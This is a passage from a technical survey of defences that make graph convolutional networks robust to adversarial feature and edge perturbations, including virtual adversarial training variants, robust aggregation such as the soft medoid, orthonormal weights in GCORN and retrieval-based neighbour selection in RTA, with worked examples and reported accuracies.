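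*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) argues for using virtual adversarial training on graphs. A GCN makes the predictions of neighbouring nodes similar, but it doesn't limit how quickly each prediction changes with the input. That input is large because it includes the features of every node in the receptive field. For a paper with nine others in its receptive field, the input has 14,330 word entries. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that the effect of tiny shifts in the inputs grows with the number of inputs.

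### Finding the worst perturbation

For a node with features $x$, VAT penalises the largest value, over all perturbations with $\lVert r \rVert \leq \epsilon$, of

$$D(r) = \text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\Vert\, f(x + r)\big)$$

The training loss includes this penalty, averaged over all nodes, labelled or not, and multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. VAT treats the clean prediction $f(x)$ as a fixed target, so a training step can reduce the penalty only by changing the perturbed prediction. GraphAT doesn't fix either of the two predictions it compares.

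The usual gradient step fails here. With no perturbation, $D$ compares a prediction with itself, so $D(0) = 0$. The divergence is never negative, which makes $r = 0$ a minimum, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. The first useful information is in the second derivatives:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H\, r$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$, and it describes how sharply $D$ curves in each direction. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points either way along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, and gives a penalty of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda$.

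With two classes, $\lambda$ has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class, and let $a$ measure how steeply the difference between the two class scores responds to the node's features (the length of its gradient). Then

$$\lambda = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25\,a^2$, and at $p = 0.98$ it is about $0.02\,a^2$. So the penalty is largest for nodes near the boundary between two classes, and training tends to move the boundary away from them. The penalty doesn't vanish where a node agrees with its neighbours, unlike the sensitivity part of GraphAT's regulariser.

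A model can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Suppose the first class leads by 1 point and training multiplies all scores by 8. The factor $a^2$ becomes 64 times as large, but $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.197 to 0.0003, so $\lambda$ drops to about a ninth of its old value. Multiplying the scores doesn't change any predicted class, with or without an attack, so a low VAT penalty doesn't prove that an attacker needs a larger perturbation.

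Computing $H$ directly would take a lot of computation, since on Cora it has about two million entries for each paper. Power iteration avoids this. It starts from a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $H$ and rescales the result to length 1. The multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the others. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product is $(2.4, 0.8)$, or $(0.95, 0.32)$ after rescaling. For a perturbation of fixed length, this one step raises $D$ from 52% to about 93% of its maximum.

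Even the product $Hd$ doesn't require $H$. Because the gradient of $D$ is zero at the clean input, its gradient at a tiny offset $\xi d$ is approximately $\xi H d$, which points in the required direction. One backward pass is enough:

$$g = \nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r = \xi d}, \qquad r \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) notes that Miyato and colleagues found one iteration to be enough in practice. The small number of classes helps explain this. Cora's seven probabilities add up to one, so only six can vary independently, and $H$ has at most six nonzero eigenvalues. The first multiplication by $H$ removes the part of $d$ in the other 1,427 dimensions. Miyato and colleagues estimate that training with one iteration takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

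### Perturbing a node's own features

Sun and colleagues apply VAT to a GCN by perturbing one node's features and leaving all other nodes' features unchanged. They call the spread of a perturbation to other nodes' predictions the propagation effect. Their penalty doesn't measure this effect, because it compares predictions only for the perturbed node.

Virtual adversarial training may still give some protection against perturbations to a node's neighbours. In the simplified GCN without ReLU, adding $\delta$ to the features of either the node or a neighbour changes the node's output by $\delta W$ times a factor that depends on the graph. The factor differs between the two cases, but $\delta W$ is the same, so weights that reduce the effect of the node's own perturbation also reduce the effect of the neighbour's.

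Sun and colleagues tested two versions. The sparse version perturbs only the entries for words a paper contains, and the dense version perturbs every entry. The dense version was consistently more accurate, which they attribute to its continuous perturbations. It also has more directions to choose from, since it can change all 1,433 entries, while the sparse version can change only 20 in a paper with 20 vocabulary words. The sparse version needs less computation, which matters on large graphs.

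Since the penalty is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda$, doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. Sun and colleagues therefore fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and tuned only $\epsilon$. The best $\epsilon$ fell as they added labels, so less regularisation worked best when more of the data was labelled.

The gains were likewise largest when few nodes were labelled. With 1% of Cora labelled, or about 27 papers, the dense version raised accuracy from 40.6% to 61.8%, but with 5% labelled, only from 78.4% to 78.6%. Citeseer and Pubmed showed the same trend.

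Sun and colleagues attribute this to the GCN's failure to learn from unlabelled nodes. If a word occurs only in papers outside the receptive fields of the labelled ones, the cross-entropy loss can't train that word's weights. VAT also uses the unlabelled papers, so it can adjust those weights. They obtained all these results on clean data and ran no attacks.

### When perturbations overlap

Deng and colleagues let the perturbation for a node cover its whole receptive field and limit its total length to $\epsilon$. This trains the model directly against changes at neighbours, and it increases the worst-case effect of a perturbation of a given length. For an end node of the three-node path, perturbing only its own features gives a graph factor of 0.417, while spreading the same length over all three nodes gives up to 0.56.

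A GCN normally trains on the whole graph at once, so plain VAT calculates the perturbations for all nodes together. Where receptive fields overlap, the perturbations made for different nodes add up. The total within a node's receptive field can then exceed $\epsilon$, and it's no longer the worst perturbation for that node.

In a small example, two nodes $a$ and $b$ share a neighbour $c$, each node has one feature, and the model is a one-layer GCN. The score of $a$ changes by 0.8 per unit of its own feature and by 0.6 per unit of $c$'s feature, and the same rates apply to $b$ with its own feature and $c$'s. With $\epsilon = 1$, the worst perturbation for $a$ adds 0.8 to its own feature and 0.6 to $c$'s, which shifts the score of $a$ by $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The worst perturbation for $b$ also changes $c$'s feature by 0.6, either up or down.

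| Perturbations applied | Total change at $c$ | Length within $a$'s receptive field | Shift in $a$'s score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one for $a$ | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both, with the same sign at $c$ | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Both, with opposite signs at $c$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When the signs agree, the perturbation exceeds the limit but still shifts the score by less than 1.44, which is the shift from the most damaging perturbation of the same length. When the signs disagree, the changes at $c$ cancel, and the training perturbation for $a$ loses more than a third of its effect. The random starting vector determines which case occurs, because $r$ and $-r$ are equally damaging to second order.

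### Separating the perturbations or choosing them together

Deng and colleagues propose two remedies. Sample-based batch virtual adversarial training (S-BVAT) applies the penalty only to nodes whose receptive fields don't overlap. It picks a random node, rules out every node within $2K$ edges of it (where $K$ is the number of layers), and repeats with the remaining nodes until it has 100. In a two-layer GCN, the chosen nodes are at least five edges apart. S-BVAT can then compute all 100 perturbations in one pass while keeping each within its own limit.

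This adds little training time. On Cora, an epoch took 0.039 seconds, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary GCN on the same graphics card. Each step covers less than 4% of Cora's papers, but the selection changes every time. The method is harder to use on a graph with a dense core, where almost all nodes may be within four edges of each other and 100 separate receptive fields may not exist.

Optimisation-based batch virtual adversarial training (O-BVAT) keeps all the nodes and accepts that they share neighbours. It searches for one perturbation matrix $R$ for the whole graph, with a row for each node, by solving

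$$\max_R\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \text{KL}\big(f(X_u) \,\Vert\, f(X_u + R_u)\big) \;-\; \gamma\,\lVert R \rVert_F^2$$

$X_u$ holds the features in node $u$'s receptive field, and $R_u$ holds the matching rows of $R$. The last term, the sum of the squared entries of $R$ multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, discourages large perturbations. O-BVAT starts from random noise and takes ten gradient-based steps, which raised the time per epoch on Cora to 0.106 seconds.

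In the three-node example, the joint search would perturb $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the same direction, with sizes in the ratio 2:2:3. The changes at $c$ then reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

The better remedy depends on the attacker. S-BVAT trains the model against perturbations confined to one node's surroundings, while O-BVAT is closer to the coordinated attack of Mafi and colleagues, which perturbs the whole graph at once.

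Deng and colleagues tested their diagnosis on an ordinary GCN trained on Cora by measuring the average divergence that each method's perturbations caused in the predictions. S-BVAT and O-BVAT both caused more than plain VAT, which supports the claim that overlap weakens VAT's perturbations. For VAT and S-BVAT, one power iteration was far more effective than random noise, and further iterations added little. O-BVAT kept improving until about the tenth step.

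The result for S-BVAT is clearer than the one for O-BVAT, because O-BVAT discourages large perturbations but does not limit their size. Part of O-BVAT's higher divergence could therefore come from larger perturbations rather than better directions.

In a further test, the predictions of models trained with S-BVAT or O-BVAT changed less under the corresponding perturbations than those of an ordinary GCN. Deng and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust. However, they tested each model on the kind of perturbation it had trained on, and they measured a divergence rather than the number of misclassified nodes. Their loss also rewards confident predictions, and greater confidence can reduce the divergence without making a prediction harder to change. On clean Cora data, O-BVAT reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for plain VAT and 81.5% for the GCN.

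### Perturbing the hidden layer

Overlap is less of a problem if the perturbation enters after the first round of mixing. In *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, Jin and Zhang (2019) perturb the output $H_1$ of the first layer instead of the features. $H_1$ already combines word features and citations, so they hope to train against feature and edge attacks together without searching for harmful edges, which takes a lot of computation. Its values are also continuous, so small changes to them make sense, unlike adding a fraction of a word to a document.

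They penalise the change that a hidden perturbation $\zeta$ causes in the final scores. The second layer turns $H_1$ into $S H_1 W_1$, so the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed scores is $S(H_1 + \zeta)W_1 - S H_1 W_1$. $H_1$ cancels, which leaves

$$\max_\zeta\; \lVert S\,\zeta\, W_1 \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with } \lVert \zeta_i \rVert \leq \epsilon \text{ for every node } i$$

The method chooses $\zeta$ for all nodes jointly, with a separate limit for each node. This corresponds to the attacker against whom averaging protects least.

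The formula has a weakness that Jin and Zhang don't discuss. It doesn't include the features, the predictions or the first weight table $W_0$. If training doubles every entry of $W_0$ and halves every entry of $W_1$, all predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls to a quarter. Only the GCN's ordinary penalty on weight size counteracts this. VAT on the input features avoids the problem because it measures how the whole network responds. Miyato and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages over penalties on the weights.

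The method nevertheless resisted attacks that it had not trained on. Jin and Zhang used the attack of Zügner and colleagues on 100 test nodes, with one to ten changes per target on Cora. The attack succeeded considerably less often than on an ordinary GCN, whether it could change only edges or features as well. Shrinking $W_1$ alone leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the penalty must also have affected training in other ways. However, the attack was not adapted to the defence.

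### Comparing predictions on the clean and the attacked graph

A hidden perturbation imitates an edge attack only indirectly. *HC-Ref* (Pei, Yang and Shen, 2023) changes actual edges instead and, like VAT, compares a node's predictions before and after the perturbation. To find the attacked graph, it lets each possible edge change take a value between 0 and 1, runs 40 steps of projected gradient descent within a budget, and then samples discrete edge changes from the result.

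Their model consists of a two-layer GCN followed by a small classifier, which they train in three phases.

1. They train the whole model normally on the clean graph. Its predictions then serve as labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. They freeze the classifier and train the GCN on attacked graphs. The loss combines cross-entropy with the divergence between the hidden representations on the two graphs, after a softmax turns these into probabilities.
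3. They freeze the GCN and train the classifier, with the divergence between the two final predictions as the penalty.

The table gives accuracy on Cora when an attacker changes 5% or 20% of the edges. One attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. The comparison includes GraphVAT and TGD, which trains on attacked graphs without comparing them with the clean graph.

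| Training method | Cross-entropy, 5% | Cross-entropy, 20% | Margin, 5% | Margin, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 75.5% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 56.1% |
| GraphVAT | 78.3% | 69.2% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| TGD | 78.4% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 72.1% |
| HC-Ref | 80.3% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

When the attacker changes 20% of the edges, most of the improvement comes from training on edge changes. Under the margin attack, TGD gains 16 points over the GCN, and HC-Ref adds less than 3 more. GraphVAT, which perturbs only features, helps much less, although it does slightly better than HC-Ref on Citeseer when the attacker changes 5% of the edges.

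Pei and colleagues also removed parts of HC-Ref to see what each contributes. Penalising only the difference between final predictions, without the separate phases, made the model more robust, but less than the full method did. Training only the classifier on attacked graphs gave worse results than an ordinary GCN, probably because the frozen GCN still passed it fragile representations.

HC-Ref trains on the same kind of attack as those in the table, but it also withstood others. Under GraD, another gradient-based attack, changing 5% of Cora's edges made the GCN misclassify an extra 10.3% of nodes and HC-Ref an extra 4.1%.

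GraphVAT looks far better here than in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, where the attacker could make as many edge changes per target node as the node originally had edges. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges, by contrast, allows about 271 changes across the whole graph, or one for every ten papers. Ngo and colleagues warn that such differences in experimental settings can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same method.

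### Embeddings as a common target

Yang and colleagues go further than Jin and Zhang by applying their expansion for feature perturbations to edges and weights as well. They conclude that all three are special cases of perturbing the hidden representations, or embeddings. For a change $\Delta$ to the propagation matrix, the extra term in the embedding is $\Delta XW_0$. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't mean that training on small embedding perturbations covers edge attacks. If a node averages over four papers and an attacker adds a fifth, the average moves a fifth of the way towards the new paper's features, which may be a large change. The altered edge also changes the mixing in the second layer. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019) make a similar claim in *GraphDefense* about training on features and training on edges, but they restrict it to small perturbations.

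Yang and colleagues tested their method, PerturbEmbedding, on three types of network and seven graphs, with random and adversarial perturbations. In 34 of the 42 combinations, it gave higher clean accuracy than perturbing features, edges or weights. Many of the differences were small. For a GCN on Cora, random embedding perturbations raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.1%, with standard deviations of about one point. The method can perturb every layer, but in the GCN they perturbed only the first layer's output, as Jin and Zhang did.

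Random noise did about as well as adversarial perturbations, giving better accuracy in 11 of 21 comparisons. This is some evidence against VAT's rationale that the worst direction matters more than a random one. But these comparisons measured clean accuracy, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, random noise gave almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. Yang and colleagues also report that PerturbEmbedding is more robust than the alternatives when they add random edges to Citeseer and to Chameleon, which has weak homophily.

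One of Yang and colleagues' baselines raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.3% to 88.4%, but reduced it on two graphs with weak homophily, from 50.7% to 27.9% on Squirrel and from 82.1% to 56.0% on Penn94. They label this baseline VAT in their results but describe it as GraphAT in their discussion. If it included GraphAT's neighbour penalty, the losses are to be expected, because neighbours in these graphs seldom share a class. If it was plain VAT, then comparing each node only with itself doesn't prevent such losses.

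## Changing how neighbours are combined

GraphAT and VAT leave the propagation matrix $S$ unchanged, so a perturbed neighbour's message still arrives with its full weight, and training only makes the network respond to it less. Other researchers change the architecture so that less of the perturbation gets through. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue that message passing introduces a weakness not found in ordinary networks, because one corrupted neighbour can distort a sum or an average by any amount.

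Ignoring the neighbours altogether would remove this weakness, but would greatly reduce accuracy where they are informative. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a GCN with an ordinary network on graphs of Amazon products, whose edges join items that customers often buy or view together. On photography products, the GCN reached 84.0% accuracy and the ordinary network 60.7%. On history books, the difference was only 2.4 points.

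The methods below therefore restrict neighbours selectively. Three of them date from 2019 to 2024, and their results compare them with the defences of those years. To compare the methods with each other, suppose a node averages five messages, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, and the last comes from an attacked neighbour. That message raises the mean from 1 to 3.

### Giving uncertain neighbours less weight

The robust GCN (RGCN) of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, represents each node as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j$ for every hidden feature. They expect attacked data to look abnormal beside the rest of the graph, and they intend the variances to absorb the abnormality. A variance-based attention mechanism then gives uncertain neighbours less weight. Before the activation function, the new mean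 of node $i$ can be written as

$$\sum_j S_{ij}\,\alpha_j\,\mu_j\,W, \qquad \alpha_j = e^{-\gamma\sigma_j}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly variance counts against a neighbour. With $\gamma = 1$, a variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and a variance of 2 gives 0.14. If the four ordinary messages in the example have variance 0.1 and the attacked one has variance 2, the result is 1.02 instead of 3. If the attacked message also has variance 0.1, the result is 2.71, and the defence achieves almost nothing.

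The method therefore depends on the attacked node having a high variance. When independent Gaussian messages are combined in a weighted sum, the variance of the sum depends on their variances and weights, but not on how far apart their means are. Two neighbours with low variances and very different means can therefore produce a result with low variance. This matters for edge attacks, where the added neighbours may be normal papers.

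Zhu and colleagues report that RGCN substantially improves accuracy on three graphs under various attacks. Later comparisons are less consistent. Abbahaddou and colleagues found that RGCN had 62.5% accuracy on Cora under a gradient-based feature attack, compared with 54.1% for a GCN. When an attacker changed 10% of the edges before training, RGCN did better than the GCN on Citeseer (68.9% against 63.2%) but worse on Cora (69.2% against 73.0%).

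RGCN loses information whenever an unusual neighbour is also a useful one. A paper that combines two subfields may have a high variance without any attack, and the attention mechanism then reduces its influence as it would for a corrupted paper. RGCN also takes longer to train than a GCN. Geisler and colleagues measured 8.7 milliseconds per epoch against 5.1 on Cora-ML, and 135.5 against 6.0 on Pubmed.

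### Replacing the average with a robust statistic

The median of the five messages stays at 1 however large the attacked message becomes. Messages in a GCN are vectors, so Geisler and colleagues start from the medoid, which extends the median to vectors. The medoid is the message with the smallest total distance to the others. In the example, each 1 has a total distance of 10 and the 11 has a total distance of 40, so the medoid is also 1.

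Choosing a single message is too abrupt for gradient-based training. The soft medoid instead takes a weighted average in which central messages count most:

$$\sum_i s_i\,x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ determines how quickly a message loses weight as its distance from the others grows. The result tends to the medoid as $T$ approaches zero and to the mean as $T$ grows. In a GCN, the formula also uses the entries of $S$ as weights.

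| Method | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 101 | 1, 1, 11, 11, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 50$ | 2.21 | 1.06 | 7.47 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 10$ | 1.12 | 1.00 | 9.03 |
| Medoid or median | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of messages that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of five messages it is 1/5, and it approaches zero as the number of messages grows. For the median of five messages it is 3/5, and it approaches 1/2 as the number grows, the highest limit possible for estimators of this kind. Geisler and colleagues prove that the soft medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at every finite temperature. An outlier's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance, which more than offsets the outlier's larger value. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves the same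 for a related statistic, the soft median.

Once the attacker controls a majority of the messages, the robust statistic suppresses the genuine ones. If the attacker sends three messages of 11, the medoid is 11, which is further from the truth than the mean of 7.

The breakdown point is also a poor guide to the effect of moderate outliers. With four messages of 1 and $T = 50$, a single attacked message does the most damage at a value of about 19, where it moves the result by 1.41. An attacker who knows the rule would therefore choose a less extreme value, which is harder to discount. Messages in a real graph are also bounded, because an added edge can only bring in a node that exists. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unbounded attack as a worst case.

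Another difficulty is that many nodes have few neighbours. A paper with one citation link combines two messages, one of them its own, so an attacker who adds two edges controls half of the resulting four. The weights in $S$ can make this worse, because a fake neighbour with four connections counts as much as two genuine neighbours with 16 each.

Geisler and colleagues combine the soft medoid with graph diffusion, which replaces the original edges with weighted links to a larger set of nearby nodes. The larger set gives the soft medoid more genuine messages to compare with outliers. On Cora-ML, each node keeps its 64 strongest links.

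### Certificates for edges and for features

Their main experiment measures certified robustness, which does not depend on any particular attack. They run the network on 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph and take a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, then with high probability, changing up to a certain number of edges cannot reverse the vote. For each number of changes, they calculate the fraction of nodes that the vote classifies correctly with this guarantee, then add the fractions. For example, if the fraction were 15% for one added edge and 6% for two, the total would be 0.21.

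The table gives the results on Cora-ML. The feature totals count both added and deleted words, so they are on a different scale from the edge totals.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certificates, added edges | Certificates, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 0.21 | 5.73 |
| RGCN | 79.6% | 0.12 | 4.64 |
| APPNP | 83.6% | 0.39 | 5.57 |
| Medoid with diffusion | 74.2% | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| Soft medoid with diffusion, $T = 1$ | 81.9% | 0.52 | 5.07 |
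| Soft medoid with diffusion, $T = 0.2$ | 76.8% | 0.66 | 2.90 |

At $T = 0.2$, the soft medoid tripled the certificates against added edges but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. At $T = 1$, it more than doubled them with almost no loss of accuracy. Diffusion without the soft medoid gave 0.20, no better than the GCN. APPNP also did well with ordinary averaging, which supports the case that smoothing over a wide neighbourhood itself provides protection.

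The certificates apply to the majority vote, and the random copies favour methods that tolerate stray edges. Each possible edge appears with probability 0.001, so a node in Cora-ML gains about three random links, compared with an average of 5.7 real ones. To test single networks, Geisler and colleagues used projected gradient descent after training to change edges equal to 25% of the total. Accuracy fell to 61.9% for the GCN and 71.9% for the soft medoid at $T = 0.2$. They computed the attack on an ordinary GCN, so it was not adapted to the defence.

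The soft medoid's protection against edge attacks came with weaker protection against feature attacks, which GraphAT addresses. At $T = 0.2$, the certificates for features fell to about half of the GCN's, probably because the soft medoid relies on very few messages at a low temperature. For example, the medoid of the messages 0, 1 and 2 is 1. If an attacker shifts the middle message to 1.3, the medoid moves by 0.3, while the mean moves by only 0.1. If every message shifts by 0.3 in the same direction, the mean and the medoid both move by 0.3, so a robust statistic doesn't help against an attacker who perturbs all the nodes together.

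Geisler and colleagues raised the feature certificates to 7.15, above the GCN's 5.73, with a different normalisation and $T = 10$. The certificates against added edges then fell to 0.10, half the GCN's. No version they tested was best against both kinds of attack.

When neighbours are informative, the soft medoid can discard the most useful one. Suppose the message of 11 comes from a genuine citation, and this neighbour is the only one whose text contains the words typical of the subfield. The medoid passes on none of this evidence, unlike the mean, which keeps some of it. The method is also slower, because it compares every pair of a node's neighbours. An epoch on Cora-ML took 5.1 milliseconds with the GCN, 41.2 with the soft medoid, and 210.9 with the soft medoid and diffusion together.

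### Limiting how far a layer can stretch a change

GCORN, the method of Abbahaddou and colleagues, still averages over all neighbours but restricts the weight matrices. In the running example, the attacked message might be 11 because the weights amplified a feature change of 1 into a message change of 10. If no layer could amplify a change, the message would be at most 2 and the mean at most 1.2.

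The restriction follows from their bound on expected sensitivity. One version of it limits the probability that a perturbation of up to $\epsilon$ per node changes the output by more than $\sigma$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\;\max_u \hat{w}_u\;\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty$$

As before, $\hat{w}_u$ is the sum of the scaled walks from node $u$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\hat{w}_u = 1$ at every node, weight norms of 3 and 2 give a bound of 0.6, and norms of 1 and 1 give 0.1. A bound above 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

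The bound assumes a fixed graph and an attacker who changes only features, but it does not assume homophily. The graph affects the bound only through $\hat{w}_u$, which restricting the model's weights cannot reduce. For the earlier hub, whose 99 neighbours have no other links, $\hat{w}_u$ is about 7 in a two-layer GCN with self-connections.

GCORN reduces the other factor by making each weight matrix nearly orthonormal, which means that $W^\top W = I$. Such a matrix cannot increase the Euclidean length of any change. In every forward pass, GCORN first rescales the matrix and then repeats a correction whose simplest form is

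$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^\top W)\big)$$

Each repetition moves the matrix's stretching factors closer to 1. A factor of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The correction is differentiable, so the network can train through it. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the hidden layer's width but does not depend on the size of the graph, which makes it well suited to large graphs.

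Orthonormality does not exactly match the bound, which uses a different norm. That norm can be as high as 8 for a 64 × 64 orthonormal matrix. Measuring perturbations by Euclidean length gives a tighter bound. Neither $S$ nor ReLU can increase the total length of a perturbation across the graph, so with orthonormal weights the total change in the scores is at most the total change in the features.

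As with VAT's penalty, rescaling the weights can lower the bound without making any prediction harder to change. An orthonormal weight matrix does more than rescale, because it magnifies no direction more than another. This removes the most magnified direction, which the coordinated attack of Mafi and colleagues exploits. However, if the evidence for the correct class lies in that direction, the restriction weakens that evidence too.

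Abbahaddou and colleagues' main experiment (2024) measured accuracy under feature attacks. The table shows the results for a gradient-based attack with access to the model. The table includes AirGNN, the method with adaptive residual connections, and Parseval regularisation, an older way to encourage orthonormal weights. OGBN-Arxiv is a citation graph with 169,343 papers.

| Graph | GCN | RGCN | AirGNN | Parseval | GCORN |
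|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 52.3% | 61.9% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| Pubmed | 66.1% | 69.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5% | 63.6% | 55.7% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

A GCN classifies about 81% of Cora correctly on clean data, so GCORN's 17-point lead over it under attack cannot come from higher clean accuracy alone. Parseval regularisation achieved most of this gain, which suggests that controlling the weights matters more than the method used. On OGBN-Arxiv, GCORN's lead over the GCN was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

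They also estimated the probability in their definition directly, by drawing perturbations uniformly from all those within the limit. GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability, but this method is close to testing against random noise. The perturbations point in random directions, and in a space with 1,433 dimensions, more than half of them are longer than 99.9% of the limit.

GCORN loses less than the other methods when neighbours are informative, because every neighbour keeps its weight in $S$. However, its orthonormal weights prevent it from ranking the feature combinations that reach the hidden layer, so it cannot magnify a faint but reliable signal from a neighbour relative to stronger, less useful ones, as an ordinary GCN can. GCORN also cannot exclude a false neighbour. Under edge attacks it had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons, but on Pubmed it fell well behind GNNGuard,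 which prunes edges.

### Retrieving neighbours instead of following edges

RTA, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues, selects new neighbours for each node in graphs whose nodes have text. It borrows from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. RTA works in three steps.

1. A language model turns each node's text into a vector, using the texts of three sampled neighbours and any training labels they have. The prompt includes an instruction to discount neighbours that conflict with the node's own text.
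2. RTA scores every other node and retrieves the five with the highest scores.
3. It averages the vectors of these five nodes, together with their known labels, and adds the result to the node's own vector. An ordinary network then predicts the class.

The score in the second step combines similarity of text with closeness in the graph:

$$S(u,v) = \lambda\,\tilde{S}_{\text{sem}}(u,v) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{S}_{\text{str}}(u,v)$$

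The first part is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The second is a personalised PageRank score, the probability that a random walker who keeps returning to $u$ is at $v$. RTA rescales both to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally ($\lambda = 0.5$). A false edge can directly raise only the second part, so a node with unrelated text may still fail to rank in the top five.

Li and colleagues tested robustness with SGA, an attack that changes edges after training and leaves the texts alone.

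| Graph | RTA, clean | RTA, edge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| History books | 87.0% | 79.3% |
| Photography products | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Computer products | 91.2% | 84.5% |

RTA lost 5 to 8 points and remained more accurate than every network it was compared with, including RGCN and a GCN that takes the median of each hidden feature. The test did not cover changes to the texts, where RTA may be more exposed than a GCN. An attacker cannot influence a two-layer GCN's prediction by editing a paper three edges away, but a text that closely imitates the target could enter the target's top five from anywhere in the graph. RTA then averages the five retrieved nodes, so a corrupted one has a weight of 1/5 and the average has the same low breakdown point as any other average.

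Li and colleagues also prove that a misleading retrieved node affects training less when the loss applies to the average of the retrieved predictions than when it applies to that node's prediction separately. The proof uses only the averaging, so it also holds for neighbours from the original edges. The result concerns the gradient during training and doesn't limit what an attacker can do afterwards.

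RTA may replace informative neighbours with nodes that merely have similar text. Its PageRank component reduces this problem, and removing it lowered accuracy on the four product graphs by 1 to 2 points. The labels matter more than this component. When Li and colleagues removed them from both the text encoding and the averaging, RTA scored 83.2% on photography products and 85.4% on computer products, below the GCN's 84.0% and 87.6%. These experiments used 60% of the nodes for training, far more than the 5% in the usual Cora split, so RTA's advantage may be smaller where labels are scarce.

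## Does the neighbour penalty stop perturbations that come from neighbours?

Robust aggregation acts directly on the messages that a node receives, whereas GraphAT addresses them less directly. Feng and colleagues want to protect nodes whose own features are intact but whose neighbours an attacker has changed, like node 3 in their drawing. But their formula perturbs the features of node $i$ itself and compares the resulting prediction with its neighbours' predictions. They describe this perturbation as "the worst case of perturbations propagated from neighbor nodes", although it starts at the node whose prediction they measure.

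A penalty that followed the argument more closely would leave the features of node $i$ alone and perturb the other nodes:

$$\max_R\; d\big(f_i(X + R),\, f_i(X)\big) \quad \text{with row } i \text{ of } R \text{ equal to zero}$$

Here $f_i(X)$ is the prediction for node $i$ given the whole feature table, and each row of $R$ has length at most $\epsilon$. Deng and colleagues do nearly this, but they perturb the node's whole receptive field, including the node itself.

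Pei and colleagues penalise a similar difference for edge attacks, the gap between a node's clean and attacked predictions, and also call their penalty a smoothness term. They argue that adversarial training with cross-entropy alone produces sharp decision boundaries, because the model bends them to classify distant attacked examples correctly. The penalty instead moves the boundary away from the node. This reasoning doesn't require neighbouring nodes to have similar predictions.

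### What perturbing every node achieves

The best argument for GraphAT's formula is that every node serves as node $i$ in turn, and that changing one node also changes its neighbours' predictions. In the simplified GCN, a change $\delta$ to one node reaches that node and its neighbours as multiples of $\delta W$, so weights that respond less to $\delta$ also protect the neighbours, as they do in VAT.

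However, the multiples can differ a lot. For the earlier hub, whose 99 neighbours have no other links, changing the hub's own features by $\delta$ moves its scores by $0.5\,\delta W$, while making the same change at all 99 neighbours moves them by $3.6\,\delta W$. If GraphAT perturbed only the hub, it would train on a shift about a seventh as large as the one the neighbours can cause.

GraphAT narrows this gap because its single forward pass perturbs the neighbours as well. How much their perturbations add depends on their directions. Suppose there are two classes and all 99 neighbours are slightly more confident in the right class than the hub is. Their perturbations then point the same way, and the hub moves three to four times as far as it would if GraphAT perturbed it by $\epsilon$ in a network without a graph. The exact figure depends on how the implementation computes the gradient.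 If half the neighbours are more confident than the hub and half are less confident, their perturbations cancel at the hub, and only the 0.5 from its own features remains.

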